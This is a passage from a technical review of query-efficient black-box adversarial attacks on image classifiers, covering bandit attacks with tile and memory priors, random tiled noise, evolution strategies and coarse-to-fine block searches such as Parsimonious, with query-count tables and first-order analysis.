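Its tiled cosine is √(36/48) ≈ 0.87, the highest any tiled guess can reach. In this example, η is 0.1 and the gradient does not change between rounds. In the first round the attacker draws u = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The slope along u is 4 − 2 − 0 + 4 = 6, so Δ = 2 × 6 × u, and the guess goes from zero to 0.1 × Δ. In the second round the attacker draws u = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the slope is 10.

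| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess after round 1 (ℓ2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Guess after round 2 (ℓ2) | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.84 |

The first probe gives the top-right tile the wrong sign, because one slope isn't enough to tell which tiles produced it. The second probe has a steeper slope, so it outweighs the first and corrects the sign. With the ℓ∞ update, the guess after two rounds is (0.92, −0.38, 0.38, 0.92). A step of size h along its signs raises the loss by 20h, compared with 12h after the first round and 22h for a step that matches the gradient's sign at every pixel.

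A real attack has 7,500 tile values rather than four, so the estimate from one probe has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the blurred gradient. The attack therefore relies almost entirely on adding up many probes.

### Memory across steps

To test whether old probes stay useful, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They were still correlated when each step had ℓ2 length 4, which is about the typical budget for the whole perturbation.

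NES discards its gradient estimate after every step, or every 100 queries under the ℓ∞ budget. The bandit attack moves the image after every pair of queries but keeps its estimate, v. If the gradient stayed fixed, after 1,000 queries v would combine 500 directions, and its cosine with the blurred gradient would be about 0.26. Without tiles, its cosine with the full gradient would be about 0.043, three times the 0.014 of a single NES estimate.

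The gradient changes from step to step. If consecutive gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.9 and each step turned the gradient in a new direction, its similarity to the starting gradient would fall below one half after seven steps. The update has no decay term, so old and new probes have equal weight in v. However, once the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget, the image moves only as v changes, and the gradient probably turns more slowly than it does along an NES path.

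### Separating the two priors

*Prior Convictions* compares three attacks on Inception v3, each on 10,000 images with a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column of the table gives averages over the images that NES attacked successfully.

| Attack | Budget | Failure rate | Average over own successes | Average over images NES broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, memory only | ℓ∞ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
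| Bandit, memory and tiles | ℓ∞ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandit, memory only | ℓ2 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandit, memory and tiles | ℓ2 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Under ℓ∞, the memory prior cuts queries by a factor of 1.4 and the tile prior by a further 1.7. Under ℓ2 the factors are 1.2 and 2.4, so the tile prior accounts for most of the gain. Together, the two priors cut queries by a factor of 2.5 under ℓ∞ and 2.9 under ℓ2. The paper's text gives the combined ℓ2 factor as 5, which its table does not support.

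The memory-only attack adds a memory to NES and also cuts the queries per image step, from 100 to 2 under ℓ∞ and from 10 to 2 under ℓ2. The larger cut under ℓ∞ may partly explain why memory appears to help more there. NES can also have a memory if the attacker adds momentum. Moon and colleagues did this for targeted attacks and found that momentum values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave nearly the same average, between 16,284 and 16,977 queries.

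The comparison doesn't include an attack that uses tiles without memory. The released code, *blackbox bandits* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018), has separate options for NES and tiling, but its results table lists the same three attacks. The closest substitute is the RGF test by Cheng and colleagues, where tiles without memory reduced queries by a factor of 1.4 on Inception v3. Because the two priors may overlap or reinforce each other, the factors in the table apply only to adding memory first and tiles second.

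The attack with both priors kept the settings tuned on Inception v3 when run on other networks. Under ℓ∞, on the images that NES broke, it averaged 594 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 1,397 for NES, and 339 on VGG-16, compared with 764. Under ℓ2, it had a higher failure rate than NES on VGG-16, 17.2% against 11.6%.

In the last column, the bandit attack's ℓ2 average for VGG-16 probably includes images on which it ran out of queries. The attack averaged 1,219 queries over the images that NES broke but 594 over its own successes. Even if the images that only the bandit attack broke had taken no queries, its average over the successes it shared with NES could not exceed about 690. If the averages for Inception v3 also include failed attacks, they understate the gain from the priors.

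### Why tiles save less than the formula predicts

By the (k·c_k)² rule, 6-pixel tiles should cut the queries by a factor of 3.2 if c₆ is 0.3 and by a factor of 9 if it is 0.5. The measured factors are 1.7 under ℓ∞ and 2.4 under ℓ2. To match the rule, c₆ would have to be about 0.22 and 0.26 respectively, not far above the white-noise value of 0.17. Ilyas and colleagues describe the measured similarity as relatively high, so it is more likely that the rule overstates the saving than that c₆ is this low.

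The usual explanation for such a gap is weaker here than in the RGF test, where the perturbation budget hardly limited the attack and the saving grew only with k·c_k. The bandit attack reaches its budget early. Five steps of 0.01 in one direction use up an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, and ten steps of 0.5 use up an ℓ2 budget of 5. After that, the attack gains only by improving its direction, which is the case the squared rule describes.

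However, the rule assumes that the gradient stays fixed while the attacker estimates it. The tiled attack uses 1,117 queries under ℓ∞, or about 560 rounds at two queries per round, and the image keeps changing throughout. Tiles make each probe more informative but don't keep that information valid for longer, so the attack can't combine evidence as efficiently as the rule assumes.

The query ratio leaves out part of the gain from tiles because it covers only images that NES could break, which are the easier ones. On harder images, the gain appears in the failure rate, which tiles cut from 11.6% to 4.6% under ℓ∞ and from 30.4% to 15.5% under ℓ2. Tiles may help most on images that the untiled attack fails to break within 10,000 queries, which have no query ratio.

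### Tile size and other settings

*Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) reports results for the bandit attack on Inception v3 with two tile sizes. With 50 tiles per side, about 6 pixels each, the attack averaged 995 queries and succeeded on 95.1% of images. With 30 tiles per side, about 10 pixels each, it averaged 1,007 queries and succeeded on 95.3%. Using the larger tiles cuts the number of unknowns from 7,500 to 2,700 but does not reduce the number of queries. If the saving depends only on k·c_k, the tiled cosine must fall by about 40% between 6 and 10 pixels, which cancels the benefit of fewer unknowns. An attacker therefore does not need to find the exact tile size for this network.

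The choice mattered more on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which Meunier and colleagues attacked with a limit of 20,000 queries:

| Tiles per side | Pixels per tile side | Average queries | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 3 | 1,429 | 530 | 29.1% |
| 20 | 1 or 2 | 1,802 | 798 | 33.8% |
| 32 | 1 (no tiling) | 1,993 | 812 | 34.8% |

Attacks with coarse tiles succeeded on fewer images but were faster when they succeeded. They look faster partly because the averages cover different sets of images, and the coarse-tile average leaves out more of the hard ones. Large tiles should suit an adversarially trained network, but these images are only 32 pixels wide, so even a 3-pixel tile removes much of the detail.

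Besides the tile size, the attack has four settings: the update rate η, the image step h, the exploration size δ and the probe length β. Their tuned values differ greatly between norms. *Prior Convictions* uses η = 100 and δ = 1 under ℓ∞, but η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 under ℓ2. Moon and colleagues tried three values each of δ, β and the tile size on ImageNet. The tile sizes were 25, 50 and 100, which appear to be tiles per side, since 50 matches the 6-pixel tiles of the original attack. The bandit attack's success rate and average query count varied more than those of their own attack, a discrete block search with one setting. Moon and colleagues had an interest in that result, but an attacker who sees only scores does have to use queries to find good values.

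With retuning, the bandit attack kept its advantage over NES at smaller perturbation budgets. At ε = 0.01, Moon and colleagues found that it broke 72.4% of images, compared with 48.2% for NES. On the images that NES broke, the bandit attack averaged 1,052 queries, while NES averaged 3,598, or 3.4 times as many. At ε = 0.05, they measured a ratio of 2.8.

The order reversed for targeted attacks. With a limit of 100,000 queries, the bandit attack succeeded on 92.3% of images with an average of 26,421 queries, while NES with momentum succeeded on 99.7% with an average of 16,284. This may be because Moon and colleagues tuned only η and h for this test and left the other settings at their untargeted values. It could also be because targeted attacks take thousands of rounds, and the bandit update never discards old probes, whereas momentum gradually does.

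### The corrected baseline

Later work should compare its results with corrected figures for the bandit attack, most of which are lower than those in *Prior Convictions*. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the released code chose which images to attack by checking whether the network classified them correctly without standardisation, the rescaling of pixel values used in training. They fixed the error and repeated the attack with both priors on 1,000 images.

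| Network | Budget | Failure rate, published | Failure rate, corrected | Average queries, published | Average queries, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ℓ∞ | 4.6% | 3.4% | 1,117 | 957 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 3.4% | 1.4% | 722 | 727 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ∞ | 8.4% | 2.0% | 370 | 394 |
| Inception v3 | ℓ2 | 15.5% | 9.8% | 1,858 | 1,486 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 9.7% | 6.8% | 993 | 939 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ2 | 17.2% | 10.2% | 594 | 511 |

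The failure rate fell in all six cases, most sharply on VGG-16. Sampling error on 1,000 images could explain some of the change on Inception v3 under ℓ∞, but not a fall from 8.4% to 2.0%. Other reruns on Inception v3 also used fewer queries than the published average. Moon and colleagues, using updated settings from the attack's developers, measured 1,030 queries and a 5.1% failure rate, close to Meunier and colleagues' results.

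The bandit attack is still in use, so the choice of baseline matters. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* adapts it, and *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) credits it with reducing queries by using prior knowledge in the gradient estimate. An attack that needs 10% fewer queries than the published 1,117 would still need more than the corrected bandit attack.

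Andriushchenko and colleagues did not rerun NES or the memory-only version, so the comparison that separates the two priors still relies on the original image selection. The same program runs all three attacks, so the error probably shifted their results in the same direction. If so, the ratios between the query counts are more reliable than the individual counts.

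## Why does a single random tiled pattern often fool a network?

The bandit attack uses hundreds of queries to work out which way to push each tile. In 2019, Meunier and colleagues found that this is unnecessary for many images, because tiles with randomly chosen signs often change the predicted class on the first attempt.

### The one-query experiment

The attack divides the image into a square grid of equal tiles. For each tile and colour channel, it picks +ε or −ε with equal probability and adds that value to every pixel in the tile. It then queries the network once. Meunier and colleagues varied the number of tiles, the budget ε (from 0.01 to 0.1) and the network. They counted tiles per side because the networks take images of different sizes. A grid of 50 tiles per side has 6-pixel tiles on Inception v3, but tiles of about 4.5 pixels on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which take 224-pixel images.

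At ε = 0.05, one random pattern changed the label on a substantial share of images for all three networks. The best number of tiles hardly depended on the budget or the network. The patterns fooled Inception v3 less often than they fooled the other two.

The early queries of longer attacks show roughly how often a random pattern is enough. Meunier and colleagues ran a baseline that draws random patterns without learning from them. It fooled the network on about 38% of images, with a median of five or six queries over its successes, so about a fifth of all images were misclassified within the first five or six draws. On VGG-16, one of their full attacks had a median of two queries. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues starts with a random pattern of stripes and has a median of one query on the same network.

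Random noise without spatial structure fools networks far less often than patterned noise. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) compared it with Perlin and Gabor noise, which are used in computer graphics to draw textures. The test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and let the noise change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels (ε ≈ 0.063). Inception v3 mislabels 22.3% of the photographs without any added noise.

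| Pattern added to every photograph | Error of Inception v3, median pattern | Error, strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Random ±ε at every value | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor noise | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin noise | 57.7% | 73.2% |

Assuming the photographs misclassified at the start stay misclassified, the median pixel noise causes errors on about 6% of the correctly classified ones, and the median Perlin pattern on about 46%. Even with 10,000 tries per photograph, pixel noise fooled Inception v3 on 46.8% of them, fewer than a typical Perlin pattern fooled in one try.

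*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports similar resistance to unstructured noise. It tested 2,000 large random perturbations on each of two images, a cat and an aeroplane, for which at least one such perturbation was known to change the label. Only 4.15% of the perturbations changed the cat's label, and 0.2% changed the aeroplane's.

### The effect of tile size, to first order

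The linear approximation of the loss explains why tiles help and why the best tile size stays put. Let s_T be the random sign of tile T, and G_T the sum of the gradient's entries inside it. The pattern then changes the loss by about

ε · Σ s_T G_T,

where the sum runs over all tiles in all three channels. The signs are independent and average to zero, so the change also averages to zero, and its variance is ε² · Σ G_T². The blurred gradient has the value G_T/k² at each of the k² pixels of a tile, so its squared length is Σ G_T²/k². By the definition of the tiled cosine c_k, that squared length equals c_k²·‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The typical change in the loss, meaning its standard deviation, is therefore

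ε · k · c_k · ‖g‖.

For pixel noise, k and c_k are both 1, so the typical change is ε·‖g‖. Tiles therefore strengthen random noise by a factor of k·c_k, the same factor by which they improve a gradient estimate.

In the 4 × 4 image used to illustrate the bandit attack, the tile totals are 8, −4, 0 and 8. The root-mean-square change in loss is therefore √(64 + 16 + 0 + 64) = 12 for random tiles and √48 ≈ 6.9 for random pixels, in units of ε. A random tiled pattern raises the loss by at least 12ε in a quarter of draws, compared with about 6% for pixel noise.

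Suppose an image changes class once the loss rises by a threshold amount. With thousands of tiles, the change in the loss follows a bell curve, and the chance of success depends only on how many standard deviations the threshold is above the mean. If it is four standard deviations above the mean for pixel noise, about one pattern in 30,000 succeeds. With 6-pixel tiles, the chance rises to 1.3% if c₆ is 0.3, and to 9% if c₆ is 0.5.

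The chance of success is highest at the tile size that maximises k·c_k, whatever the threshold, the budget or the length of the gradient. Changing ε raises or lowers the whole curve of success against tile size but does not move its peak, which agrees with what Meunier and colleagues saw. Explaining why the peak also stays in place from one network to another requires assuming that the gradients are smooth over a similar fraction of the picture in all three networks.

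The factor k·c_k grows as long as the gradient's entries inside a tile mostly agree in sign. Once a tile covers several regions with unrelated signs, their contributions partly cancel and k·c_k levels off. It falls if neighbouring regions tend to have opposite signs. With one tile per channel, the pattern is a uniform shift in colour, which a classifier trained on photographs in varied lighting is probably robust to. A flat stretch near the peak would explain why the bandit attack needed almost the same number of queries with 6-pixel and 10-pixel tiles.

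### Where the linear account falls short

The linear approximation explains the best tile size better than it explains how often the patterns work. In the test by Ilyas and colleagues, the step that misled the classifier on over 60% of images kept only 20% of the gradient signs, so to first order it raised the loss by a fifth of ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the 268,203 entries of a gradient follow a bell curve, their absolute values add up to about 413·‖g‖, so the step raises the loss by about 83·ε·‖g‖. Random 6-pixel tiles change the loss by only about 3·ε·‖g‖ even if c₆ is 0.5, and half the time they lower it. A gradient with a few dominant entries would narrow this gap, but probably not close it. If the loss were linear, random tiles would fool the network only on images very close to a class boundary.

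The loss is unlikely to stay linear when every input value moves by 0.05 at once. Its curvature adds a term proportional to ε² that, unlike the linear term, does not average to zero over random signs, so random noise can raise the loss on average. This term grows faster with ε than the linear one, yet the best number of tiles hardly changed between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, so the curvature presumably favours tile sizes similar to those the linear term favours.

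The number of classes also matters, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes. A pattern that fails to raise the score of the closest wrong class may raise another's, and even the reverse of a successful pattern can succeed through a different class.

The patterns may also fool networks because they resemble the textures of particular objects. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples*, Perlin noise often led networks to label images "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain". Of the misclassifications caused by the most effective Gabor pattern, 37.8% were "window screen". This can't be the main mechanism, though, because about 80% of the Perlin patterns shifted at most a tenth of the photographs to any one label.

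*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) points to the network's architecture. It tested cosine-like waves one at a time, adding the same wave to every small image, and some waves fooled convolutional networks on at least 90% of the images. Changing a single pixel fooled them on almost none. Multilayer perceptrons, which have no filters that slide across the image, resisted the waves better in most cases.

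Meunier and colleagues suggested that Inception v3's architecture explains its greater resistance. Its blocks run convolutions of several sizes in parallel, and some of these may react less to tiles of a given size. The researchers did not test this by changing the filters. Accuracy might also explain the difference. In the procedural-noise test, VGG-19 was the most fragile network, followed by ResNet-50 and Inception v3, the same order as their error rates on clean photographs (29.4%, 25.9% and 22.3%). A more accurate network may leave more distance between an image and the nearest class boundary.

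### From one pattern to evolution strategies

If one random pattern often works, a natural next step is an evolution strategy, which generates several random candidates, compares their losses and generates new candidates around the best ones. Unlike NES, the strategies in this attack rely only on which candidates did better.

In the continuous version of the attack, the search adjusts one unrestricted number τ per tile and channel, and the perturbation there is ε·tanh(τ). Because tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, every candidate stays within the budget, and the attack never has to project the image back into the allowed range.

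The simplest strategy is the (1+1)-ES. It adds a random change to all the tile values of its current pattern, tests the result with one query and keeps the better of the two patterns. The usual rule doubles the size of the changes after a success and shrinks it by about 16% after a failure, so the size stays about the same overall when one change in five succeeds. Meunier and colleagues drew the changes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution, with about 30% of standard draws beyond ±2 compared with less than 5%. Since tanh(2) is about 0.96, the Cauchy version pushes many tiles almost to +ε or −ε.

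CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation) draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution, moves its centre towards the best of them, and reshapes it so that directions that produced better candidates become more likely. It can learn, for example, that two tiles should change together. With 50 tiles per side there are 7,500 tile values, and their covariance matrix has about 28 million distinct entries. Diagonal CMA keeps only the variances, so it treats the tile values as independent.

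The discrete version searches only patterns in which every tile is at +ε or −ε. It adjusts the probability that each tile gets +ε and draws a new pattern for every query. Two queries with the same probabilities can therefore return different losses, which makes comparisons noisier, but every query uses the whole budget. Both signs are equally likely at the start, so the first query is the same as the one-query experiment. The continuous version starts with smaller changes. If the values of τ are standard normal draws, the typical change in a tile is only about 0.63ε.

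Meunier and colleagues report these results on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Tiles per side | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 50 | 995 | 95.1% |
| CMA-ES, continuous | 50 | 630 | 99.2% |
| Bandit attack | 30 | 1,007 | 95.3% |
| Diagonal CMA, discrete | 30 | 424 | 97.7% |

Each evolution strategy uses the same grid as the bandit attack above it, so tile size can't explain the difference. CMA-ES used about a third fewer queries and cut the failure rate from 4.9% to 0.8%. The gain comes from the search, the large perturbations it tries from the start, or both. For targeted attacks, where a random pattern is much less likely to work, the best evolution strategy succeeded on every image in an average of 6,662 queries, under a limit of 100,000.

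*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) presents a similar attack, RIBA, which also searches over ε·tanh and learns a mean and a spread for every value, much as diagonal CMA does. It adds a very small network that learns from past queries to predict how well a pattern will do, so the attack can refine its guesses between queries. On ImageNet, RIBA searches 32 × 32 patterns and enlarges them to image size. Its median query count was 22.5% lower than that of the best competing attack on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but its average on Inception v3 did not match the Square Attack's. So a coarse search grid is useful on a network without Inception's convolutional design.

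### Low medians and missed images

The discrete attack takes a median of 20 queries on Inception v3 but an average of 424, so the slower half of its successes must average at least 828. An attacker can learn little about 2,700 tile values from 20 queries. Even if each query measured the slope in a new direction, the resulting estimate would have a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the blurred gradient. The quick successes are mostly luck, on images that the network would have misclassified under many random patterns.

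Images differ greatly in how easily random patterns fool the network. The baseline that learns nothing broke its easy images almost at once and left about 62% unbroken. If every image had the same modest chance of falling to each new pattern, thousands of draws would have broken nearly all of them. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples* found the same split, with one large group of photographs on which most patterns fool the network and another on which hardly any do.

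An attack's median depends mostly on its starting pattern, and its success rate on how well it searches when that pattern fails. Full-strength random corners are a strong starting pattern, which explains the low median of the discrete attack. On the remaining images, its search relies on noisy comparisons, ignores relations between tiles and can't draw detail finer than 10 pixels. CMA-ES with 50 tiles has none of these limitations, and it failed on about a third as many images. Because the two attacks differ in all three respects, the comparison does not show which difference matters most.

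If each failed image counts as 10,000 queries, the discrete attack averages about 644 queries and CMA-ES about 705. CMA-ES has the lower average once a failure counts as more than about 14,000.

### Adversarially trained networks

Tiled evolution strategies did much worse against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on which Meunier and colleagues had also tested the bandit attack. A random starting pattern should rarely fool this network, because it was trained on much stronger perturbations. Small images also limit the benefit of tiling. The factor k·c_k can never exceed k, so tiles about 3 pixels wide strengthen random noise at most threefold.

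Some forms of adversarial training protect less well against such patterns. The procedural-noise test included a version of Inception-ResNet v2 trained on adversarial images generated using several other networks. With 1,000 Perlin patterns per photograph, the attack fooled this version on 79.4% of photographs and the ordinary version on 87.0%.

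## What does searching from coarse to fine blocks add?

The bandit attack, the tiled evolution strategies and the 2026 attack RIBA all use a fixed grid, so the attacker must choose the tile size in advance. Large tiles leave fewer values to choose, but they limit how closely the final pattern can follow the gradient. A coarse-to-fine search first chooses values for large blocks, then splits each block into smaller ones and continues from the pattern it already has.

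### ZOO and AutoZOOM

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses an early version of coarse-to-fine search. Each step takes 256 queries to estimate 128 gradient values. On Inception v3, the attack first searches for a 32 × 32 × 3 perturbation and enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values. When the loss stops falling, the attack moves to a 64 × 64 grid and later to a 128 × 128 grid, each time starting from the perturbation found so far.

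Chen and colleagues tested the hierarchy on one image, a bagel that the attack had to make the classifier label "grand piano". With the hierarchy, the attack first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without it, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 steps. Because this was a single image chosen for its difficulty, the result doesn't show how much the hierarchy usually reduces the number of queries.

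*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) replaced the value-by-value estimates with random directions. In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, it averaged 14,229 queries, compared with about 2.2 million for ZOO. Both attacks searched the same small space, with about 1.15% of the original dimensions, so its size can't explain that difference. In a separate test that isolated the effect of the small space, the ImageNet attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries when it searched all the input values directly. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), the reduced space saved only 35–40% of queries. AutoZOOM keeps one grid throughout, so these results are evidence for searching a coarse space but not for refining it.

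### Searching only the corners of the budget

Moon, An and Song developed the idea further in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, with an attack called Parsimonious. In the linear approximation, the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget changes every value by exactly +ε or −ε, so it is a corner of the cube of allowed perturbations.

The loss is not really linear, so Moon and colleagues also ran white-box PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most of the perturbation values ended at the limits, ±ε, and ImageNet gave similar results. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a weaker concentration, with 70.4% of values at ±ε in 1,000 examples from AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Searching only the corners, where every value is ±ε, therefore excludes some good perturbations but makes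 the search much simpler.

An attack now consists of choosing a set S of blocks that get +ε, while all other blocks get −ε. Each colour channel has its own blocks. The aim is to maximize F(S), the loss on the resulting image. The attack needs no gradient estimate, step size or probe length, and its only setting is the size of the first blocks.

### Greedy insertion and deletion

The search starts with S empty, so every value is at −ε and the image is slightly darker all over. The marginal gain of a block is the change in F when the block joins S and its pixels move from −ε to +ε. To first order, the gain is 2ε·G, where G is the sum of the gradient entries inside the block. The attack then proceeds as follows, until the classifier gives a wrong label or the queries run out:

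1. Measure the gain of every block outside S, with one query each, and rank the blocks by gain.
2. Take the top block and measure its gain again, because earlier insertions may have changed it.
3. If the new gain is positive and no smaller than the next block's recorded gain, add the block to S. If it is smaller, put the block back in the ranking with its new gain. If it leads the ranking but is not positive, stop inserting.
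4. Run the same procedure on the blocks in S, moving a block back to −ε when that raises the loss.
5. Split every block into four, let the new blocks inherit the old signs, and return to step 1.

This is lazy evaluation. A plain greedy search would measure all remaining blocks again after every insertion. If half of 192 blocks join S, that would take 13,872 queries, more than the usual limit for the whole attack. Lazy evaluation can take as few as 288. Moon and colleagues process the blocks in batches of 64 to avoid measuring every block before making the first change.

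In the 4 × 4 image from the bandit example, the four 2 × 2 tiles have gradient totals of 8 (top left), −4 (top right), 0 (bottom left) and 8 (bottom right). If the loss is linear, the all-negative start lowers it by 12ε. Switching each block to positive would change the loss by 16ε, −8ε, 0 and 16ε respectively, so the attack inserts the top-left and bottom-right blocks, and the deletion pass changes nothing. After 11 queries the loss is 20ε above its original value. The attack then splits the blocks into single pixels and finds one more useful change, in the bottom-left corner. This brings the increase to its maximum of 22ε, but the second level takes 20 queries to add the last 2ε.

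### Diminishing returns

Lazy evaluation is safe if a block's gain can only shrink as S grows. The recorded gains are then upper bounds, so if a block still ranks first after we remeasure its gain, it is the best choice. Set functions with this diminishing-returns property are called submodular.

Moon and colleagues show with a small counterexample that the attack's loss is not submodular. Their classifier has two inputs, both 0, and the loss log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)), with ε = 1. The loss is 0.13 with both inputs at −1, 0.69 with one at +1, and 2.13 with both at +1. Raising an input from −1 to +1 therefore adds 0.57 to the loss if the other is still at −1, but 1.43 if the other is already at +1. Gains can grow because the loss is nearly flat while the classifier is confident and becomes steeper as confidence falls. The search may therefore record too low a gain for a block it measures early,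 and may delay choosing it.

They also prove a guarantee that allows for such violations. It assumes that F is never negative. When diminishing returns hold exactly, a search that alternates insertion and deletion until nothing improves reaches at least a third of the best possible value, either with S or with all its signs reversed. When they don't, the proof adds a correction ξλ to the best value, where λ is zero or negative and measures the worst case in which two blocks gain more together than separately, and ξ counts pairs of blocks. For example, if there are 192 blocks, and S and the ideal set each contain half of them and have half their blocks in common, ξ is about 9,200, so even a tiny violation makes the guarantee empty. To save queries, the attack also makes only one pass at each level, so it may stop before it reaches the point the theorem describes.

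The practical evidence is better. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy insertion alone reached losses comparable to white-box PGD's, and alternating insertion and deletion reached slightly higher losses. Ranking the blocks helps only when they interact. If the loss were exactly linear, each block's gain would never change. An attack that immediately kept every helpful change would then reach the same pattern with one query per block, whereas Parsimonious uses at least three on each block it inserts.

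### How far 10,000 queries go

The tiled cosine c_k helps explain why large blocks should come first. If the block totals and the single gradient entries have distributions of similar shape, the absolute block totals add up to about c_k times the sum of the absolute entries. Once the search has settled all blocks of side k, using roughly d/k² queries, it has obtained about a fraction c_k of the largest possible first-order gain. A search that tests single values in random order obtains only a fraction q/d after q queries.

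On ImageNet, Parsimonious uses a 256 × 256 × 3 grid (196,608 values) and enlarges it to 299 × 299 pixels by copying the nearest value. The first level has 192 blocks, each 32 pixels wide. With 192 queries, a search over single values obtains about 0.1% of the possible gain. A search over these blocks obtains about 3% even when the gradient is white noise (c₃₂ = 1/32), and 10% if c₃₂ is 0.1. The white-noise figure equals the cosine that 192 random directions would give, √(192/196,608). Large blocks therefore beat single values even without smoothness, but they need smoothness to beat the random directions of NES.

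Each split quadruples the number of blocks, but the share obtained rises only from c_k to the tiled cosine of the next smaller block size. Even for white noise, the share only doubles. The gain per query therefore falls at every level, so a search that starts with fine blocks uses its first queries where they achieve least.

The number of queries grows quickly as the blocks get finer. Each level needs at least one query per block, because the attack tests blocks outside S for insertion and blocks inside S for deletion. The last column of the table gives the highest spatial frequency that the blocks can form by alternating in sign, in cycles per image side.

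| Block side on the grid | Side on a 299-pixel image | Blocks | Least queries to finish this level | Fastest alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37 | 192 | 192 | 4 |
| 16 | 19 | 768 | 960 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 3,072 | 4,032 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 12,288 | 16,320 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 49,152 | 65,472 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 196,608 | 262,080 | 128 |

A 10,000-query attack has at most 5,968 queries left when it reaches the 4-pixel blocks, so it can test fewer than half of them. Real attacks test even fewer, because each insertion also takes a repeated measurement and a deletion test. For example, if half of the first 192 blocks join S, that level takes at least 384 queries.

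Most successful attacks end much earlier. The median untargeted ImageNet attack took 237 queries, so it ended while searching the 32-pixel blocks or just after the first split. The average was 722 queries, too few to finish searching the 16-pixel blocks.

Within the limit, the attack can fully control patterns of up to 16 cycles per side and only some of those between 16 and 32, although the grid can represent up to 128. For large blocks with random signs, about 60% of the perturbation's power lies at or below the alternation frequency in both directions. The rest comes from the blocks' sharp edges, and the attack can't adjust it separately. Searching from large to small blocks therefore also means searching from low to high frequencies, so we can't tell from the attack's success alone whether it needs few queries because of locality or low frequency.

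### Results against other attacks

Moon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on ImageNet and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The query limit was 10,000 for untargeted ImageNet attacks, 100,000 for targeted ones and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the average number of queries over the images that NES attacked successfully.

| Test | Parsimonious, success | Bandit attack, success | White-box PGD, success | Parsimonious, queries | Bandit attack, queries |
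|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 376 | 603 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.03 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 99.9% | 537 | 774 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | 81.3% | 72.4% | 99.5% | 852 | 1,052 |
| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | 99.9% | 92.3% | 100% | 7,371 | 26,421 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, ε = 8/255 | 48.0% | 38.6% | 47.2% | 247 | 520 |

On ImageNet at ε = 0.05, NES succeeded on 80.3% of images and averaged 1,660 queries. As ε shrinks, the coarse-to-fine attack's lead over the bandit attack in success rate grows from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points, but its reduction in queries on the easier images falls from 38% to 19%. One possible reason is that a smaller ε requires patterns that follow the gradient more closely, so the search has to use the fine levels, which take more queries.

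At ε = 0.01, white-box PGD still fools the classifier on nearly every image, while Parsimonious fails on almost a fifth. On CIFAR-10 the two are nearly level, and the 20,000-query limit helps explain why. Parsimonious starts there with 4×4-pixel blocks, again 192 of them, and can set every pixel individually in as few as 4,032 queries. It succeeds on only eight more images in 1,000 than PGD, which ran for 20 steps of fixed size, so this isn't evidence that the search beats a strong white-box attack.

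Moon and colleagues' attack differs from the bandit attack in several ways: it searches only the corners of the allowed perturbation region, selects blocks greedily and splits them into smaller ones. They did not run the same search with one fixed block size, so the contribution of splitting alone is unknown. They did vary the size of the first blocks and found that starting at 64 or 128 pixels instead of 32 made little difference. The 64-pixel level has only 48 blocks and the 128-pixel level only 12, so starting too coarsely wastes few queries. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the right block size in advance.

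### SignHunter: halving the array

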